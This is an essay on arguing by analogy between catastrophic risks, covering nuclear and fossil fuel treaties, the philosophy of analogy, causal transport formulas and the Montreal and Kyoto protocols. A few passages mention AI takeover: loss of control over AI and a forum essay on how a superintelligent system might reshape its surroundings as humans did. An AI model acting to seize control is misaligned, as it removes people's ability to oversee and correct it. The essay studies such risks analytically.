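# Analogies between catastrophic risks: when strategies transfer and when they do not

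## Comparing catastrophic risks and borrowing their remedies

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill people or wreck societies on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, severe climate change, asteroid strikes and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and officials who work on one of these dangers often propose copying or adapting a treaty, an inspection scheme or a set of safety rules that seems to have worked for another. This saves effort and lets advocates point to something that already exists, but it can also carry over assumptions that were true of the original danger and are false of the new one.

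The proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty takes its structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. *Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty* (Newell and Simms, 2019) proposes a counterpart to each of the NPT's three parts. Countries would stop opening new reserves of coal, oil and gas, just as states without nuclear weapons forgo them under the NPT. The counterpart to disarmament would be the managed decline of existing mines, wells and pipelines. The NPT also promises help with civil nuclear power to states that forgo the weapons, and poorer countries would similarly get help with clean energy. *To Tackle Climate Change, Keep Fossil Fuels in the Ground* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2021), which is sympathetic to the proposal, grants that the analogy "seems far-fetched" at first glance.

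The idea of a fossil fuel treaty has since gained supporters, but countries have not agreed on one. In April 2025 the campaign behind it, Fossil Fuel Treaty (2025), counted 16 countries calling for an official mandate to negotiate. PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reported that a coalition of countries seeking a faster move away from fossil fuels went into the UN climate talks in November 2026 without Colombia, one of its founding members.

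Suppose the NPT did make the world safer. How much reason does that give anyone to expect the same from a treaty on oil?

### The form of the argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives it a simple form, which comes to this:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
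3. So, plausibly, T has Q too, or something close to it.

S is the source domain, the better-known case, and T is the target domain, the case somebody wants to learn about. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out in a table with one column for each domain. An argument that Thomas Reid made in 1785, for life on other planets, fits the table well:

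| Source: Earth | Target: Mars |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | *so it may support life* |

Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in the table. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two domains. Vertical relations, which are mostly causal, connect the items near the top of a column to the item at the bottom. Reid's table has many horizontal relations but few vertical ones. Mars matches Earth in many rows, but nobody had shown that having a moon or turning on an axis lets a planet support life. Reid seems to have sensed the weakness, since he concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that the other planets had inhabitants.

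The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced names for the rows in 1921. The positive analogy is everything on which the two domains agree, and the negative analogy is everything on which they differ (each difference is a disanalogy). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the neutral analogy, which consists of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. Q always starts out in the neutral analogy, because people who already knew whether T had it would not need the argument.

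### A treaty in two columns

In a policy argument, Q is "this strategy reduces the risk". The argument below puts the fossil fuel proposal in this form, taking most of its details from Newell and Simms's comparison.

| | Source: nuclear weapons | Target: fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Countries own the weapons; the damage crosses borders | Countries own the fuel; the damage crosses borders |
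| Positive analogy | An international agency can take stock of what exists | An agency could map reserves, and satellites can see mines and wells |
| Negative analogy | A few powerful states had the weapons and wanted to keep others from getting them | Most countries already have some reserves |
| Neutral analogy | States gave up the weapons in return for civil nuclear technology | Would producers give up extraction in return for clean energy? Unknown |
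| Q | The treaty reduces the risk of nuclear war | *So a treaty would reduce the risk from warming* |

Newell and Simms do not push the argument this far. They acknowledge doubts about the NPT, such as the slow pace of disarmament and the ease with which a state can withdraw, and say they want it as a precedent for structure and speed more than for effectiveness. If the bottom entry in the table's left-hand column is doubtful, similarities between warheads and oilfields cannot make the conclusion on the right sound.

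Even if the NPT did work, advocates have to explain why, which commits them to a vertical relation. According to Fossil Fuel Treaty, earlier global treaties worked in large part because countries negotiated them in forums that decide by majority, so an ambitious group could go ahead and no single state could block the outcome. The UN climate talks decide by consensus. Researchers could test the campaign's causal claim about the source domain by looking for treaties that did well under consensus rules and treaties that failed under majority voting. If the claim is right, advocates should borrow the voting rule, and the NPT's three parts may not matter.

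The negative row suggests that the NPT may have spread because the strongest states had a selfish interest in keeping others out of a small club. Newell and Simms recognize that fossil fuels have no such club, but they propose a substitute motive. Powerful countries that have promised to leave fuel in the ground will want to stop others from free-riding by drilling while enjoying a safer climate. This could work, but only where powerful countries mean to keep their promises, and the early evidence was poor. In November 2021, days after returning from the Glasgow climate summit, US President Joe Biden approved the largest sale of offshore oil and gas leases in the country's history, as the Council on Foreign Relations article pointed out.

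States negotiated the NPT between 1965 and 1968, in the middle of the Cold War, and Newell and Simms took this to show how quickly such an agreement can come together. Almost six years after their article, in April 2025, supporters of the fossil fuel treaty campaign were still calling for a mandate to start negotiating. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the three years cover only the NPT's negotiation and leave out whatever it took to get states to start negotiating. But that omission also weakens the NPT as a precedent, since getting states to start negotiating has so far been the hard part for a fossil fuel treaty.

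### Explaining, suggesting and justifying

People compare risks for at least three purposes, and a comparison that is good enough for one may be far too weak for another.

Sometimes an analogy is meant only to explain. Someone who compares oil reserves to stockpiled warheads may just want to convey that ownership is national but the harm is global. The comparison succeeds if the listener understands that point about oil, even if it fails in every other respect. The main hazard is that listeners will infer more similarities than the speaker meant. *Beware of phantom metaphors* advises science teachers to be very explicit about which features carry over and to discuss the differences that could mislead.

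A comparison can also suggest a hypothesis. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. He knew that metal points attract the fluid, and he proposed an experiment to find out whether they also attract lightning. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. Schaumann guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people confirmed it. In both cases the analogy only had to show that an idea was worth testing, which is a low standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this sense of "plausible", roughly "worth investigating", from the sense in which plausibility is a degree of probability.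 Much of the fossil fuel proposal is plausible in the first sense. For example, the NPT required a stocktake of who had which weapons, which suggests a public register of who controls which fossil fuel reserves. That idea is worth investigating whatever one thinks of the NPT.

Justifying a policy is harder because it requires a stronger conclusion. The conclusion is that a strategy will reduce a risk, or is at least likely enough to do so that governments should spend money and political capital on it rather than on something else. Under a standard guideline for judging analogies, an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker, so the same similarities support this conclusion less well.

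The record of analogies in science is not reassuring either. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton lists some that failed. The dark depressions on the moon look like seas but hold no water. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid would, so physicists inferred that it was a conserved substance, but it is neither conserved nor a substance. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so physicists wrongly concluded that light must have one too. Norton points out that a warning about weak analogies would hardly have helped those physicists, because the analogies looked strong on the facts then available. He also quotes the logician Stanley Jevons, who advised in 1879 that nobody should rest satisfied with "mere analogy" but should try to find the general laws governing the case.

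Sometimes analogy is all we have to go on. Archaeologists who found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru could not ask the potters what they meant. They could observe that potters in Peru today mark their work so they can reclaim it from a shared kiln, and infer that the ancient marks served the same purpose. Someone planning for a catastrophe that has never happened is in a similar position, and requiring proof would prevent them from acting. I think this is a good argument against banning analogies from policy.

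This argument has less force as a defence of any particular borrowing, because a planner, unlike the archaeologist, can usually study the target directly. Newell and Simms do this when they argue that monitoring would be feasible because fossil fuel projects are large and few, satellites can observe them, and firms already measure their output for tax purposes. None of these facts comes from the NPT, and they support the proposal better than the analogy does.

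In practice, these purposes overlap. A comparison first used to explain a risk can become a habit of thought and determine which proposals people draft. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and spent years searching the light atoms emit for the patterns a vibrating fork would produce. Quantum theory eventually explained that light in an entirely different way. The physicists could check their analogy against measured spectra, but people comparing catastrophic risks often have less evidence to test theirs.

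### Why catastrophic risks invite comparison

Planners for catastrophic risks seldom have anything like those spectra. Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every day. But two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, and a machine has never taken over, so planners can't calculate how often such events happen (asteroid strikes are a partial exception). The obvious place to look is a related risk with a longer history.

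*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that warnings about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, are easy to dismiss because no such system has ever existed. The essay then pairs thirteen ways such a system could go wrong with cases in which a similar pattern has already done serious harm. For example, a more capable newcomer may rearrange its surroundings to suit itself, as humans have done to other species. These cases are a reply to the charge that the failures are pure fantasy, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the failures are, because the author looked for cases that ended badly. An estimate would also require cases in which a stronger newcomer arrived and the others did fine.

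Catastrophic risks also mostly rule out trial and error. Schaumann could test the drug on mice and then dogs before anyone gave it to a patient, and a mistake at any stage would have been small. Governments can rehearse inspections and revise the rules of a nuclear treaty, as the parties to the NPT do at their five-yearly reviews, but they cannot risk even one small nuclear war to test whether the treaty works.

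Precedents are also scarce. Besides the NPT, Newell and Simms mention the treaties on landmines, chemical weapons and tobacco, and the restrictions on ozone-depleting substances, asbestos and leaded petrol. That is nearly every precedent available to them, and the cases differ in dozens of ways. Half a dozen cases are too few to estimate what inspections contribute after accounting for the number of parties, the cost of substitutes and the state of world politics, so people pick one or two and reason by resemblance.

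The same scarcity affects the source domain too, though this is easier to overlook. No nuclear war has followed the NPT, but none had broken out between nuclear powers before it either, and deterrence or luck might explain the peace. When a catastrophe is rare, its absence is weak evidence that the remedy worked, so Q is uncertain in the source domain as well as the target.

### Comparison without copying

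People can learn from other risks without adopting any of the institutions that manage them. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a chapter by Seth Baum and three co-authors for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), is an example. It appeared in 2022, but Baum had announced it in December 2019, so it predates the AI systems now in use.

The chapter compares AI with four better-studied risks, each of which shares a different feature with AI. Biotechnology, like AI, is risky but has many beneficial applications. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the long argument over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, show how controversies over such a technology can unfold, though how far the parallel with biology extends is disputed. Nuclear weapons resemble AI in their possible importance to major military powers, and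 the first race to build them shows what an AI race could look like. Global warming, like AI, involves powerful companies pursuing profit, and AI companies could play down the danger as the fossil fuel industry did. Asteroids and AI both pose risks of the highest severity, and policymakers learned to take asteroids seriously despite what Baum and colleagues call a high "giggle factor".

From the four together the authors draw general lessons:

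- The extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make anyone act on it.
- Incentives, and cultural and intellectual leanings, affect how people perceive a risk, perhaps most of all when its size is uncertain.
- Efforts to reduce a risk often succeed or fail according to whether the people who stand to lose from them give their support.
- Wider social and political conditions heavily shape both the risks and the efforts against them.

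These claims are modest, and they hold despite differences between risks that would make a borrowed treaty unworkable. The lessons concern how people and governments respond to danger. Those people and governments are much the same in every case, so the vertical relations have a fair chance of holding in the new domain, even though an asteroid has almost nothing in common with a language model. The variety of sources also helps, because a pattern common to asteroids and oil companies is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of either. The evidence is still limited, since there are only four cases and they were hand-picked.

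Lessons this safe offer a regulator little practical advice. The one about people who stand to lose comes closest, and it applies to the fossil fuel treaty as much as to AI. Nigeria is among the countries most vulnerable to climate change, but it is also Africa's largest oil producer and wants to sell its oil quickly, while there are still buyers. Newell and Simms would give such countries more time and a great deal of money. The Council on Foreign Relations article noted that wealthy nations have so far failed to keep much smaller promises. A government in Nigeria's position has more reason to study that record than the structure of the NPT.

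## Which differences between domains matter

An opponent of the fossil fuel treaty could list many differences between oil and nuclear warheads. For example, states earn money by selling oil and people burn it every day, whereas no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A supporter could list many similarities. Comparing the lengths of the two lists is a tempting way to judge the analogy, and textbooks partly encourage it. The standard guidelines collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include the rules that more similarities make an analogy stronger and that more differences make it weaker.

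### Why counting fails

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this idea in 1843. He thought that every resemblance between two things makes it slightly more probable that they share some further feature, unless we already know that the resemblance is irrelevant. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, states this as a rule and rejects it. The rule is to infer that the target has the feature, with a degree of support that increases with the number of similarities and decreases with the number of differences.

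One counterexample involves swans. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties among swans as "has the same length as" has among line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups. Under the rule, this gives some support to the idea that line segments of the same length also gather in groups, but it should give none.

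Counting similarities and differences also lacks a common unit. Wolfgang Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, asks how anyone could compare a match in colour with a mismatch in size. An advocate of an analogy can always lengthen the list of similarities by splitting its entries. For example, "countries own the weapons" becomes three similarities if the advocate adds that countries store them and guard them.

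A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. Similarly, copying the NPT's easy exit terms would make a fossil fuel treaty more like the NPT but probably weaker.

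Whether a difference between two domains matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Mary Hesse, whose two-column table the fossil fuel example used, tried to restrict attention to differences in "essential" properties, but no property is essential in general. A rectangle and a box differ in their number of dimensions, which seems essential, yet some results about rectangles also hold for boxes. In the fossil fuel example, satellite monitoring depends on oil wells being large and staying put, while the money they bring in matters far more for a bargain in which states give up extraction.

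### A stated connection and no known obstacle

Bartha's own proposal starts from the vertical relations, which hold within each domain, and has two requirements. First, the advocate of an analogy must state a clear connection, within the source, between the features that the domains share and the feature that the advocate wants to project onto the target. Bartha calls this the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so no part of it can depend on something the target is known to lack. He calls this the potential for generalization.

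An example from geometry shows how the two demands work together. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association here is a proof of the rectangle result. If the sides of a rectangle are s + d and s − d, the perimeter is 4s whatever d is, and the area is s² − d², which is largest when d is zero. So evening out two unequal sides always adds area. A critic can then ask whether this step requires a flat figure. It doesn't, because evening out two unequal edges of a box, while holding its surface area fixed, always adds volume. So the extra dimension is a disanalogy that doesn't weaken the analogy.

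Bartha imagines an enthusiastic advocate defending an analogy to a polite but moderately sceptical critic. The advocate has to explain why the strategy worked in the source domain. A critic who says only that oil is not a weapon has not yet offered an objection.

Ignorance makes the second demand easier to meet, though, because nobody knows of any obstacles in a domain that nobody has studied. This weakness may be tolerable for Bartha's purposes, because *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes analogies as a way "to decide which conjectures are worth exploring". But an analogy can justify a policy only if somebody has looked for the obstacles.

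John Norton thinks that the search for general criteria is a mistake. *Analogy* (Norton 2011) argues that each sound analogical inference rests on a particular fact about the two systems, which he calls the fact of analogy. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. Mountain tops on Earth catch the morning sun in the same way, so he concluded that the moon has mountains, and he estimated their height. According to Norton, this conclusion follows from the bright points and the fact that, on both bodies, light travels in straight lines and tall things block it. In his view, the resemblance itself adds no support, and talk of similarity is just a convenient way to express the inference.

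If Norton is right, people who compare risks should spend less time comparing them and more time finding facts like those Newell and Simms gave about monitoring mines and wells.

Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal rule exists, but objects that Norton's account fits only some analogies, because the shared fact is often what people are trying to discover. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a charged hollow shell exerts no electrical force on things inside it. A hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational force inside either, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley conjectured that electrical force does too. A law covering both forces would have justified the inference, but Priestley did not know it yet. Most people who borrow strategies for catastrophic risks are in his position. They suspect that some mechanism operates in both domains, and knowing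 that a shared mechanism would justify the borrowing does not help them find out whether it exists.

Still, both philosophers focus on what causes the result in the source case. Reiss (2017) counts a difference between two systems as important if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation. For example, whether more money in circulation raises prices depends on a country's banking system, so a difference in banking matters to that claim. A relevant difference is therefore one that changes whether or how well the borrowed strategy would work.

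Pietsch defends a similar test, that a predictive analogy holds if source and target differ only in causally irrelevant ways, and discusses several objections to it. Two relevant differences can cancel each other out. A factor that normally matters may have no effect, like a lit match when there is nothing to burn. And almost anything can become relevant in the right setting. The position of the stars at someone's birth has no effect on their life, unless they are superstitious and a frightening horoscope changes what they do. So no list of harmless differences between, say, biology and computing can be permanent, and each strategy needs its own list.

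### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) discusses a well-documented case of a strategy that failed to transfer. A World Bank nutrition project covering about half of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave extra food to young children and taught their mothers how to feed them better. Malnutrition fell, and the bank's evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the area. The bank then funded a project in Bangladesh on the same model. After six years, Save the Children UK found as much malnutrition in areas with the project as in areas without it.

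Carers in the project areas had learned some of what they were taught about feeding children. But many families gave the child the project's food in place of the usual share, which went to somebody else. The project had taught people who did not control the food, because in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many joint households the mother-in-law ran the home.

Cartwright calls the conditions that a policy needs in order to act at all its support factors. She asks for them as one of four things that must be in place before success somewhere counts as evidence about somewhere else:

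- The same causal principle has to hold in both places.
- The target has to have the support factors.
- The concrete things that the policy acts on have to play the same role in both places. In Tamil Nadu a child's mother was usually the person who decided what the child ate, and in Bangladesh she often was not.
- Every step between the policy and the result has to lead on to the next. Pressing fathers to attend parenting classes may make them better informed, but where men experience the pressure as a public humiliation it may make them aggressive instead.

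The third requirement is easy to miss because things with the same name can play different roles. The NPT's civil nuclear technology and the fossil fuel proposal's clean energy are both help with energy. But if the nuclear offer worked, it was presumably because those states valued the technology more than the weapons they gave up, and a government that depends on oil exports may not value solar panels more than its oil. Very different things can also play the same role, so a strategy may transfer between domains that look nothing alike.

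Cartwright, in *Will Your Policy Work?*, compares support factors to the ingredients of a pancake, since leaving out the eggs does not produce three-quarters of a pancake. Her example is smaller school classes, which improved children's results in a randomised trial in Tennessee. California passed a law to shrink its classes in spring 1996 and carried it out widely by the autumn, which took 18,400 extra teachers and as many rooms. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers, held classes in unsuitable places and took space from other activities that help children learn. Results generally failed to improve and sometimes got worse. Tennessee had enough good teachers, and the World Bank's *I've been reading* adds that all the schools in the Tennessee trial had space for the extra classes.

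Officials in the United States advise schools to look for trials in "school settings similar to yours". For California, that might have meant another state with many children who do not speak English at home, a large technology industry, or a Pacific coastline. Cartwright points out that looking for these similarities would not have revealed the problem, a shortage of teachers and classrooms.

Cartwright has explained the failure in two ways that are not quite equivalent. On the pancake account, small classes achieve nothing without good teachers. In *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’*, she says small classes have a stable tendency to help, which poor teaching and poor rooms then outweighed, much as gravity still pulls on a pin that a magnet lifts. The disappointing results are compatible with both accounts, but anyone borrowing the policy would want to know which is right. If the pancake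 account is right, California got nothing for its money, whereas if small classes did help, the same badly taught children would have fared even worse in large ones, and the policy has some value even in bad conditions.

Cartwright also puts the role of support factors in an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)$$

Here u is a person or place, Y is the outcome, X is the policy, W is other causes, and a is the part of the outcome that depends on neither X nor W. The support factors are all included in b, which is how much the policy contributes for a given u. A good trial measures the average of b over its participants, but that average may not reveal that b is zero or negative in some places. A target with the same causes but a different mix of support factors will have a different average, and sometimes it can be calculated.

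### A formula for carrying results across

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causal inference, have worked out when such a calculation is legitimate. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that earlier writing on the subject consists mostly of lists of "threats", things that might go wrong when researchers apply a result elsewhere. They suspect that threats are popular because citing one looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. The same is true of arguments about catastrophic risks, where critics risk nothing by pointing out a disanalogy. Pearl and Bareinboim look instead for licences, the assumptions that would make a transfer valid if true.

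In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the treatment and y is the outcome.
- do(x) means that somebody imposes the treatment, as an experimenter does. People who choose a treatment for themselves may differ from those who don't, so merely observing them can mislead.
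- z is a group, in this case an age group.
- P is a probability in the source population (Los Angeles), and P* is a probability in the target (New York).
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in group z in Los Angeles when somebody imposes the treatment.
- P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who belong to group z.
- Σ with a small z beneath it means "add this up over all the groups".

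The left-hand side is the probability the researchers want. They take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and average these results, weighting each by that age group's share of New York's population.

Suppose, to take an example closer to risk policy, that one industry runs a scheme in which workers report hazards. The scheme cuts accidents by 40% at sites where the law protects people who report, but by only 5% at other sites, where workers mostly keep quiet. A second industry wants to borrow the scheme. This legal protection covers 90% of sites in the first industry but 20% in the second. Without the scheme, every site in both industries has a 10% chance of an accident in a given year.

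| | Yearly chance of an accident with the scheme | Share of source sites | Share of target sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law protects reporters | 6% | 90% | 20% |
| No legal protection | 9.5% | 10% | 80% |
| **Chance across all sites** | | **6.35%** | **8.8%** |
| **Cut from 10%** | | **36.5%** | **12%** |

The target figure is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 9.5% = 8.8%. A manager who had seen only the first industry's headline result would expect a cut of 36.5% and get 12%. Legal protection is a support factor here, and its scarcity in the second industry is a relevant difference. This suggests working on the law first rather than rejecting the scheme. If every site in the second industry had protection, the cut would be 40%, larger than the first industry's 36.5%. Cartwright argues more generally that a borrower should aim for a good mix of support factors, not the mix the source happened to have.

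The formula transports probabilities. Averaging the percentage cuts gives the same answer only because every site started at 10%. If sites without protection had started at 20% in both industries, the scheme would lower the second industry's probability from 18% to 16.4%, a cut of about 9%.

If workers report on paper in the first industry and online in the second, and this affects neither what they report nor what managers do about it, the estimate stays at 12%. But the reason for the difference is important. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers know how well people in each city speak the language but not how old they are, and that language skills don't change the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, the researchers can ignore the gap in skills. If the gap exists because New Yorkers are older, it is a sign of an age difference, which may well change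 the treatment's effect. The figures on skills can look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know how the gap came about. Online forms would be a similar warning sign if only large firms used them and large firms were slower to fix hazards.

The formula fails in a last variation. Suppose the law protects reporters at 20% of the second industry's sites, but the courts rarely enforce it. Workers know this, so the scheme cuts accidents at those sites by 10% instead of 40%. The overall cut is then 6%, half of what the formula predicts. Adjusting the shares cannot fix this, because the protected sites do not respond as those in the first industry did.

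Donal Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. They may have more or less of some factor, the factor may have a stronger, weaker or even opposite effect, or the causal pathway may be missing. Reweighting deals only with the first. In one of his examples, extra lessons help pupils in one place by reviewing the material, but hurt pupils in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. Adjusting for how many pupils take extra lessons would then push the prediction in the wrong direction.

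The strategy also must not change which group a site belongs to. If the scheme worked best at sites where staff trusted their managers, and also increased that trust, the share of trusting sites before it began would be the wrong weight. Pearl and Bareinboim instead use the share that would exist with the treatment in place.

Health researchers use such methods on real data. *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention*, for example, applies the result of a trial in schools to the young people in an English survey. Nobody can fill in the formula for a fossil fuel treaty, because there is no randomised trial of the NPT, let alone separate results for different kinds of state. The formula is more useful there for getting critics and advocates to be specific. A critic who names a disanalogy can say whether it makes a support factor rarer or changes how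 the strategy works where the support factor is present. An advocate has to defend the assumption that like cases respond alike, which is usually the hardest part.

### The extrapolator's circle

The second industry could test that assumption by running the scheme at some of its own protected sites and counting accidents. But it would then know how well the scheme works there and would no longer need the first industry's results.

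Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks (1996) raised this problem for animal experiments. *Causal Disanalogy I* examines the standard view that laboratory animals are causal models of people, so that a drug's effect on a mouse predicts its effect on a patient. To know that the mouse is a good enough model, researchers have to know that the drug works through similar causes in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the mouse. Daniel Steel named this the extrapolator's circle. In Khosrowi's abstract version, X causes Y in the source through an intermediate step Z. To show that the target is similar, researchers have to show that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y, which already establishes that X leads to Y in the target.

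The circle is a much bigger problem for analogies used to justify a policy than for those used to suggest one. LaFollette and Shanks (1995) themselves accept a second use of animals, as "hypothetical analogical models", which they consider exceedingly valuable for discovery. People can use a source domain to work out which mechanism to look for in the target, and that remains useful even if what they find there eventually makes the source redundant.

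Steel replies that researchers can trace the causal process in the source step by step, then compare the source and target only at the stages where significant differences are likely. They can often check fewer stages by choosing one close to the outcome that every route has to pass through, since an earlier difference that mattered would show up there. Partial knowledge of the target can then be enough, as long as there is good reason to expect the unchecked stages to be alike.

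His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in several animal species, but to very different degrees, because the species break it down differently. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, so researchers could not simply blame the poison. They compared how people and different animals process it. Rats process it much as people do, but mice do not, so the evidence from rats deserved more weight.

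Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin researchers had an advantage that policymakers usually lack. People had already eaten the mould and developed cancer, and the researchers had to work out whether one had caused the other. He calls this attributive extrapolation. In predictive extrapolation, nobody in the target population has yet experienced the intervention or its effect, so there is no process to trace and the late stages that Steel would check have not happened. Khosrowi concludes that in such cases the statistics economists prefer cannot show whether the populations are alike, and that economists may need qualitative evidence.

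The problem is worse when the catastrophe has never happened. Suppose that the second industry in the invented example fears one enormous accident of this kind. The scheme is supposed to work in four steps: the law protects workers, workers report hazards, managers fix them, and the accident becomes less likely. Managers can observe the first three steps, even in a small pilot, but not the last. Workers may well notice loose railings while the accident would come from a design flaw that nobody on site can see. Steel recommends looking closely at the stages near the outcome, but in this case nobody has seen those stages.

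The early steps are still worth checking, because the plan fails if any one step fails. If no reports come in, the managers don't need to check the later steps. This makes the method better at ruling out a borrowed strategy than at supporting one. It can also take little work. According to Cartwright, people learned about the role of mothers-in-law in Bangladesh by reading the anthropological literature, which somebody could in principle have read before the project began.

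The final step has to rest on knowledge that does not come from past catastrophes. Physics sometimes supplies it. Cartwright's example is gravity, which Galileo could study with balls on a slope and Euler could use a century later to calculate the path of a cannonball. Similarly, we can work out that pushing an asteroid years before impact would make it miss, without having seen one destroy a city. A treaty depends on how governments will behave under pressures they have not yet faced, and there are few dependable laws for predicting that. Cartwright quotes Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, who said in 2010 that economics probably has few "genuinely 'deep' (and therefore stable)" relationships. Economics has far more data than arms control.

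## From the ozone treaty to the climate treaties

Governments opened formal talks on global warming in the late 1980s, soon after concluding the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That treaty restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

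Ozone depletion and climate change look alike. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) lists seven similarities. For example, the gases stay in the air for a very long time, they come from many countries, and no country can solve either problem alone. Rich countries caused most of both problems, so poorer ones can reasonably ask for help with the cost. Yet the ozone treaty succeeded, while the first climate treaty with numerical limits, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, achieved little.

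### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their CFCs by 1998. This was a compromise between the United States, which wanted a 95% cut, and the European Community, which wanted a freeze. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000. Developing countries could increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to start cutting.

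Trade rules gave countries a reason to join. The treaty's *Article 4* (UNEP) required each party to stop importing the chemicals it controlled from countries outside the treaty within a year of the treaty taking effect. Bans on products containing them were to follow. The treaty also limited consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports (FCDO, 1990), so a country could not meet its limits by closing its own factories and buying CFCs from abroad.

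In 1987 the ozone treaty offered poorer countries only technical assistance, but the parties added a fund in 1990. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007, which covered developing countries' compliance costs.

The industry was also small. Only 38 companies in the world made CFCs and "you can put them all in one room," the former Dutch environment minister Pieter Winsemius says in an old article that a reader quoted on Roger Pielke's newsletter. By 1986 American producers had made good progress on substitutes, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that rivals could not move production to those that stayed out.

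The substitutes were within reach but not ready, and the treaty helped by offering a worldwide market to whoever finished developing them. The cost turned out lower than anyone had forecast. The climate blog *In It for the Gold* (2011) quotes Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, calling it "simply wrong" to conclude that the treaty was easy because the substitutes were ready.

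By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the protocol and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. The treaty was not the only cause of this decline. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and many countries made cuts before the protocol took effect and went further than it required. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projected that the ozone layer would shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by 1.2% under the treaty. If those projections are roughly right, most of the benefit came from bringing in countries that would not have acted alone.

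### What the climate treaties copied and left out

Ozone negotiators first agreed on a general convention, the Vienna Convention of 1985, and then set numerical limits in the Montreal Protocol. Climate negotiators followed the same sequence with the Framework Convention of 1992, which had no numerical limits because the United States resisted them, and then the Kyoto Protocol. They also copied Montreal's use of targets and timetables and its more lenient treatment of poorer countries, but much of the rest of Montreal's design is missing or different in Kyoto.

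| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts | Permanent, and repeatedly tightened | About 5% below 1990 on average, for 2008–2012 only |
| Developing countries | Later limits, with the same end point | No limits |
| What the limits cover | Production and consumption | Emissions inside each country, whoever buys the goods |
| Countries outside | Ban on trade in the chemicals | No trade measures |
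| Help for poorer countries | From 1990, a fund to cover their costs | Mainly credits for individual projects |
| Gases | Separate limits for each group of chemicals | Carbon dioxide and five other gases or groups of gases in one basket |

Brazil had proposed a Clean Development Fund for developing countries. The United States successfully argued for changing it, according to Moomaw's *Can the International Treaty System Address Climate Change?* (2013). The Kyoto Protocol instead established the Clean Development Mechanism, which lets rich countries buy credits that projects in poorer countries earn by cutting emissions.

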